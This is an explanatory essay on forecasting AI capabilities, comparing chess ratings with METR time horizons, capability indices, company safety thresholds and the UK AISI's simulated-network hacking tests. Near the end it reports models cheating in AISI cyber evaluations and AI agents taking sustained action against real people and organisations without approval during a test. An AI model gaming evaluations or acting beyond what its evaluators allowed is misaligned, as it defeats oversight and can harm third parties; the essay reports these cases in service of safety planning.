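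Anyone who had measured the individual steps would have seen the improvement coming. But people who want the task done care about success on the whole task, where the jump is real. Predicting that jump also requires an accurate forecast of the steps. If a forecaster expects 90% per step, give or take three percentage points, the forecast for the whole task runs from 25% to 48%. Real tasks also don't always follow the formula. A model that detects its mistakes can do better than the formula implies, while one that lacks a necessary skill will fail however reliable it is at the rest.

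### A rating without opponents

Researchers give language models thousands of different tests, most of which are useful only for a short time. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that single tests are poor forecasting tools because nobody has yet written a test hard enough for a 2035 model, so its score can't be predicted. To measure a long-run trend, forecasters therefore need some way to link old tests to new ones.

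One solution treats each question as an opponent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a model from educational testing for its maths index, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Apart from a, this is the Elo formula with the question as the opponent. If a is 1, a model one unit above the question's difficulty gets it right 73% of the time, and a model two units above gets it right 88% of the time. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models took both tests, much as two chess players can be through shared opponents.

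In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put models and tests on one scale in this general way. They used it to forecast capabilities and to estimate that training was becoming about six times as efficient each year. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a scale of the same kind, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores around 130 and GPT-5 about 150.

The index gives forecasters a common scale, but it has no equivalent of the champion's rating, the most useful point on the chess scale. No score marks where a model becomes as good as a person, because tasks don't rank in the same order of difficulty for people and models. The index is also an average, so if most of its tests cover mathematics and programming, it mostly measures those skills.

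### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its scale directly on how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR paid people with relevant expertise to do the tasks, with bonuses for speed or success, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. According to the review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 50 minutes in 2025. The horizon therefore doubled 10½ times in six years, or about once every seven months.

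The ten-step table suggests why horizons might grow like this. Halving the error rate per step from 10% to 5% roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete, from 6.6 to 13.5. If developers cut errors by a constant proportion each year, the horizon grows exponentially.

Task length is an uneven measure of difficulty, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved steadily would seem to improve quickly through the first range and then slow down.

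A bigger limitation is that METR's tasks are mostly software tasks that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in its November update, METR also tried tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

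Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from test scores with figures from real research work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If horizons doubled every four months, a factor of 33 would equal about 20 months of progress, enough to change a predicted date substantially but not to postpone it by decades. Naam also found that the gap was growing, which would make the delay longer.

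### Testing a forecast on later models

To test a forecasting method fairly, researchers hide some results, fit a trend to the rest and compare its predictions with the hidden results. David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) did this for BIG-Bench, a collection of varied tasks. Owen used models with up to a certain amount of training compute to predict the scores of models with ten times as much. The predictions were off by 6 percentage points for the average score on a hard subset of the tasks, and by an average of 18 points for single tasks. An 18-point error could be the difference between a model that usually fails and one that is right half the time. Average scores are easier to predict because the errors on different tasks partly cancel, but they don't show which tasks the next model will be able to do.

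Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran a larger comparison. It fitted eight curves to four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a definite date. It fitted each curve using only the models released up to some date, predicted the capability of later models, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. Its main test was the prediction error over the following six months.

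On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests), two straight lines predicted progress best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools.

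This method could not have predicted the change itself, because nobody could draw the second line until several reasoning models existed. Several upward-bending curves also did nearly as well as the pair of lines. The curves and the pair of lines give similar forecasts for the next six months but very different ones for the next five years.

In the 2025 paper *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best systems would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by the start of 2026. The best score that developers had announced by then was about 81%. The forecast was good, although a test already near its maximum leaves little room for large errors.

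### When the slope changes

If the growth rate changes, a forecast is off by a little at first and by a great deal later. In early 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The table extends it using three doubling times. The first two are the long-run and 2025 figures from ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The third, about 3.5 months, is the figure *METR Time Horizons* reports for models released since 2024.

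| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Time to reach a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 17 hours | 56 hours | 35 months |
| 135 days | 33 hours | 212 hours | 22 months |
| 107 days | 53 hours | 566 hours | 18 months |

After one year the fastest forecast is three times the slowest, and after two years it is ten times. A forecaster has to choose between the rates while there is still little evidence of a change. METR suggested in its first report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points.

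In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes making that choice. In January 2026 she expected a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, somewhat above the long-run trend, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March she expected more than 100 hours by December. Having too few hard tasks can make a trend hard to measure. METR's estimate had a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours because it had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once.

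The trend in OpenAI's losses changed even more sharply. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In the nine months to November it fell by about 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. That put OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend, slightly more than AI Impacts' figure for the 2008 jump on the Swedish chess rating list.

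Whether the steep stretch continues depends on its cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. If so, it is a catch-up that will end, as the one in chess did after 2008. If AI systems are instead speeding up the research, the line could stay steep or get steeper. Mowshowitz notes that the sample of unseen text was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

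The capability indices did not change pace at the same time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output. So even a sevenfold change in the speed of one measure was not enough for forecasters to predict what would happen to another.

People disagree about Anthropic's acceleration for similar reasons. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the gain to AI doing research (discussed in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The blogger nostalgebraist, in a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, objects that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling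 of pace in 2024, when AI could not have helped much. Anthropic's speedup might be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later. OpenAI led the field after the first speedup and Anthropic after the second, so a chart of the best model at each date looks like one trend accelerating twice, even though each company may have sped up only once.

Recent predictions that a period of fast progress would end have done poorly. In 2025 a comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that reinforcement learning might give a one-time gain worth less than a year of progress. That was a sensible reading of the evidence, but the faster pace continued into 2026.

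### How recent forecasts fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with the results. The table gives some of these forecasts and results. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test, and superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting world events.

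| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
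| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | over 1,000 AI researchers (median): about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last error is 28 years, while the median forecast of the 43 experts asked in 1989 about the chess victory was off by three years. The chess experts were eight years from the event and could look up the best programs' results. The AI researchers answered in December 2024, less than two years before the event, but had no rating that tracked progress toward solving open problems. Todd did little better, giving the event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that nobody had solved.

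He gives two reasons why his forecasts were low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between it and the old one. He had also misread low scores. Going from 2% to 4% on a test roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, as does going from 10% to 20%. The gain from 2% to 4% is therefore a much larger improvement than one from 10% to 12%, although both add two percentage points. Elo ratings already measure improvement by the change in odds.

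Some forecasts expected faster progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd thinks their six-month predictions usually came true in six to 18 months. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but progress fell well short. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five well-known predictions that had come due. Four had failed, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are more likely to be extreme. Todd's sample is mostly numerical forecasts about tests and revenue, where AI progress has been fastest. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far.

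### Language models playing chess

Chess is a direct way to test whether general progress predicts a particular skill, because a language model can play opponents with known ratings. In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a piece of text instead of holding a conversation. When people gave it the opening moves of a game in standard notation, it continued with good moves. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher had it play hundreds of games against chess engines and estimated its rating at about 1750, the level of a good club player, though it tried an illegal move in 16% of the games.

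OpenAI had not set out to build a chess player, but *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, and only those of players rated 1800 or higher. The earlier model may well have learned from similar data. No forecast of its rating is well known. Someone who knew about the data could have guessed that a model that imitated those games well would play at roughly the same level, but outsiders did not know about it.

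General capability would have been a poor predictor of how well later models played chess. GPT-4 was much better at almost everything else, but its chat version played worse and broke the rules more often. In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight tested newer models against Stockfish at its lowest setting, and nearly all of them lost badly, while the 2023 model won. When o3 won an exhibition tournament for general models in August 2025, Magnus Carlsen guessed that it played at about 1200 and that the runner-up, Grok 4, played at about 800. Carlsen was judging from a few games, but even if his estimate was far off, o3 was still weaker than the 2023 model, which was two years older and scored far lower on almost every other test. These results are too old to show how well the models of late 2026 play.

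The models played chess poorly partly because of how people prompted them. In a second round of tests, Dynomight found that newer models played much better if they first wrote out all the moves of the game so far.

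## Anticipating dangerous capabilities in AI models

OpenAI can safely learn after a release that its model plays chess well, but it needs to know earlier if the model can break into company networks or help someone make a biological weapon, because safeguards take time to build. The largest AI companies have therefore published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to extra safeguards. A threshold is useful only if the company notices early enough that a model is approaching it, so these frameworks depend on the kind of forecast people once made for chess and Go.

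### What triggers a threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines most thresholds by what a model would let people do. One covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Another covers models that could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon of that kind.

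Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more numerical. The company considers it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, and AI doing the research is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Because an expectation is enough, the threshold can be met before any model has shown the ability.

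OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. OpenAI does not release a model with a High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with a Critical capability needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In cybersecurity, Critical roughly means that a model can attack well-protected real systems by new methods without human help.

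OpenAI also acts before it has proof. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework relies on "early warning evaluations". Each has an alert level set low enough to flag a model that might reach the threshold before the next round of tests, so setting the level requires a forecast of how much models could improve between rounds.

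The companies time their tests differently. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for a round of tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of further training. A rule based on compute makes tests more frequent when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold increase takes about ten months, and if that pace doubles, it takes about five. Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports, including one in February 2026 and one in August that assessed its models as of 15 July. OpenAI's August announcement shows that it tests some models during development.

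### Anthropic's doubled rate of progress

In Anthropic's hypothetical example of a doubled rate, training compute triples and methods become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold increase. If training compute still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3), which would normally take three years.

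*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses similar reasoning to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra puts the speedup in methods at two to three times. If computing power for experiments matters as much as researchers' labour, the labour has to speed up by the square of this figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so she guesses that the required labour speedup is now about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. A company could therefore meet a threshold of "twice as fast" when each researcher works about ten times as fast as before.

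In its first filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, it said it had done so. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate of a roughly twofold speedup, after eleven weeks of work with access to Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup.

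These figures are too imprecise to show whether the observed rate had doubled, because the interval includes values well below and well above two. Cotra concludes from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. A growth rate is a slope, so nobody can measure a change in it precisely until several more models exist. Counting expected progress avoids that wait but makes the date depend on the company's judgement.

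The earlier reports show how much that judgement can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the Risk Report describes.

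METR (2026) had been more critical of the February report, finding its conclusion inadequately supported. The report relied partly on a small staff survey. It also left out the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it, which is close to what METR later found. Outside forecasters did no better; Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

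### The UK's simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model succeeded in six of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be due to chance.

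AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger security controls, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results from 1 December. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run.

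Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds the details shown in the table.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Luck is unlikely to explain these successes. A model with a success rate below 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of winning all 12 runs.

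The conditions favoured the models in some ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, so the results do not reflect what the public can do with them. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But the models had no human help. They formed and tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

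A pass-or-fail record shows two sudden changes in 2026, one on each network. Measures of partial progress gave some warning of the first. AISI reported in April that on The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, while Mythos Preview averaged 22. Opus 4.6 was released in February, so anyone who counted steps could see then that a model was getting halfway through the attack.

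AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, as METR does for software tasks. In November 2025 it thought they were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over the nine months to November, time horizons would grow 2.2-fold at the slower rate and 3.8-fold at the faster one. To turn either figure into a date for Zero Energy, a forecaster would also have needed to know how long the attack would take an expert.

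The security company Irregular tested the two OpenAI models on either side of the second change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Equivalent rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 408 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 154 |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 198 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | – |
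| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 236 |

The last column treats each set of tasks as an opponent and applies the Elo formula. GPT-5.6 Sol already had a fair amount of ability before the change, though its score of zero on Zero Energy doesn't show it. But even the largest gain in the table would not have predicted the result. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true chance of beating Zero Energy was 10% per run, a gain of 408 points would give its successor a 54% chance per run, and about one chance in 900 of winning 11 out of 11.

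Smoother measures would therefore have shown by spring 2026 that models were improving fast and could complete large parts of an attack. That was reason enough to start preparing, but not enough to predict the month when models would complete a whole attack. AISI had such measures, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, still wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The hardest network took five months to build, and models took about seven months to go from first beating the small network to beating it reliably.

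### How this differs from forecasting chess

Chess forecasters had an almost fixed target, because the champion's rating hardly changed. Defenders of computer networks, however, can use the same AI models as attackers to find and repair weaknesses, so a forecast depends on the difference between two rates of improvement, which is harder to estimate than either rate alone. In a hypothetical case where attackers start 100 points behind and gain 60 points a year while defenders gain 40, attackers catch up in five years. If each rate could be wrong by five points, catching up could take from just over three years to ten. If defenders never improved and attackers gained 20 points a year, the same possible error would give a range of four to seven years.

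Attackers can also choose their targets, so a criminal does not have to beat the best-defended company, whereas the goal in chess was to beat the world champion. For a small business with weak security, April's result may matter more than December's.

Every rated chess game helped measure the same ability. Cyber ability has several measures, and they do not rank tasks consistently by difficulty, since both OpenAI models did better on Irregular's Hard challenges than on its Medium ones. Biological capability is even harder to measure because nobody can safely run the real test. Evaluators instead ask questions about related knowledge, or measure how much a model helps people with harmless laboratory work, and then have to judge what the results mean for weapons. Biosecurity forecasters have no known equivalent of the chess champion's rating, because they do not know which test score corresponds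 to the danger.

The chess record was also public, apart from some private development. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. Outsiders also lack data on the newest models. Mowshowitz points out that someone with data only on released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Data on the unreleased models rule this out. The situation resembles Go in late 2015, when only DeepMind knew how strong AlphaGo was, except that METR could see internal evidence and publish its main conclusion.

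In chess, winning the match was the event people wanted to predict, but a successful attack on a simulated network is only evidence about real-world harm. Such harm also requires someone who wants to cause it, a way around the model's safeguards and a target that fails to respond. AISI noted earlier in 2026 that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. Cheating can also make scores too high, and AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

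Testing an AI model can itself cause harm, which was never a concern with chess programs. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without AISI's approval. A model can therefore cause harm before outsiders have access to it.

### How early to start preparing

Developers can allow for late or inaccurate warnings by starting to prepare when a model is still some distance below the threshold. The necessary safety margin is

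margin = r × (T + L) + E + G.

Here r is the rate of progress, T is the time between tests and L is the time needed to put safeguards in place. E is an allowance for forecast error, and G is one for gains from better prompting or tools, which can raise a model's capabilities above the level measured in testing.

T and L both count because, in the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger in one round of tests and nobody notices that it has passed the trigger until the next round. The developer then needs time to respond, and models keep improving throughout.

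The numbers and scale in the table are invented, and the danger threshold is 100 points. The allowance for forecast error is a quarter of the progress expected during the wait, and the allowance for prompting and tools is always five points.

| Case | r, points a month | T, months | L, months | r × (T + L) | E | G | Margin | Start preparing at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rate | 2 | 3 | 5 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 25 | 75 |
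| Doubled rate | 4 | 3 | 5 | 32 | 8 | 5 | 45 | 55 |
| Doubled rate, monthly tests | 4 | 1 | 5 | 24 | 6 | 5 | 35 | 65 |
| Doubled rate, monthly tests, faster response | 4 | 1 | 3 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 25 | 75 |

Doubling the rate raises the margin from 25 points to 45. To keep the margin at 25 points, the developer has to halve the total time for testing and response, from eight months to four. More frequent testing is not enough, because the response alone takes five months.

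Suppose the rate doubles and the developer changes nothing. In the worst case, a model scores just below 75 points on one test and 87 on the next, three months later. Safeguards are ready five months after that, at the end of month eight, but models pass 100 points in month seven. If better prompting adds five points, they pass 100 at the end of month five, three months before the safeguards are ready.

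Progress can also come in a sudden jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, with Mythos Preview, from April, using scores read by eye from Anthropic's graph. The index rose by about eight points in two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months. On the invented scale, the same jump would be 12 points instead of the expected four. The extra eight points are twice the allowance for forecast error at the original rate. Testing partly trained versions of a model would help, because the developer could see part of the jump before training ended.

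The allowance for prompting and tools also matters. AISI found that raising the limit on computation during a test changes a model's measured ability and how fast the best models seem to be improving. AISI's February estimate of cyber time horizons allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, while some runs on The Last Ones used up to 100 million. An attacker who is willing to pay for more or longer attempts may get better results from a model than its evaluators did.

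The formula assumes that the developer knows where the threshold is on the scale. If the developer puts it at 100 points but the danger begins at 90, the margin has to be ten points larger. For biological weapons, this uncertainty could easily exceed everything else in the table.

### Objections to early thresholds

Critics argue that the thresholds are too vague to trigger action reliably. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's 2025 document gives no details of the tests for each level and does not yet specify the responses to Critical levels. Anthropic admits in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. A company under commercial pressure could use that freedom to decide that its model is just below a threshold. The August wording about a factor of two shows how small differences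 in judgement can change the public message.

One reply is that a vague threshold can still prompt action if doubt about whether a model has crossed it counts as a reason for safeguards, as under OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule. "Beating the world champion" was also ambiguous in chess, with possible dates nine years apart, but anyone who needed to prepare for it would have started well before the earlier date. This reply works well for starting preparations but less well for costly restrictions, which companies have reason to delay. For those, the company needs to name a test, a baseline and an outside judge in advance.

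Early triggers also have drawbacks. If the developer in the example starts preparing at 55 points and progress then falls back to the original rate, models take almost two years to reach 100. In the meantime, strict safeguards may block legitimate work by security staff and biologists, and competitors may not wait. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

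But an early trigger does not have to bring in every restriction at once. At 55 points, the developer could test more often and design safeguards without switching them on. These steps are far less burdensome, and they shorten the later response, which reduces the margin needed. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier thresholds could trigger less demanding measures. The right amount of caution depends on the stakes. If responding too late would do 20 times as much harm as preparing unnecessarily (again an invented figure), preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing it exceeds 5%.

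The last objection is that board games are a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. They have fixed rules and clear results, programs can easily play unlimited practice games, and chess programs did not speed up the research that produced their successors. A forecaster who applied the pace of progress in chess to AI research or hacking would have been badly wrong in 2026.

Games can still show how large forecast errors may be under good conditions. Trend lines in chess were off by a few years, and Go forecasts made just two years before AlphaGo were off by more. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities usually rely on worse data, so a developer should not assume smaller errors without evidence. This is only a presumption, because AI companies test new models far more often than anyone tested Go programs and can act on the results within days. The comparison with games also fits some dangers better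 than others. A computer can check whether an attack on a simulated network succeeded, much as it can check who won a game, but it cannot check whether a model's advice would produce a working biological weapon.
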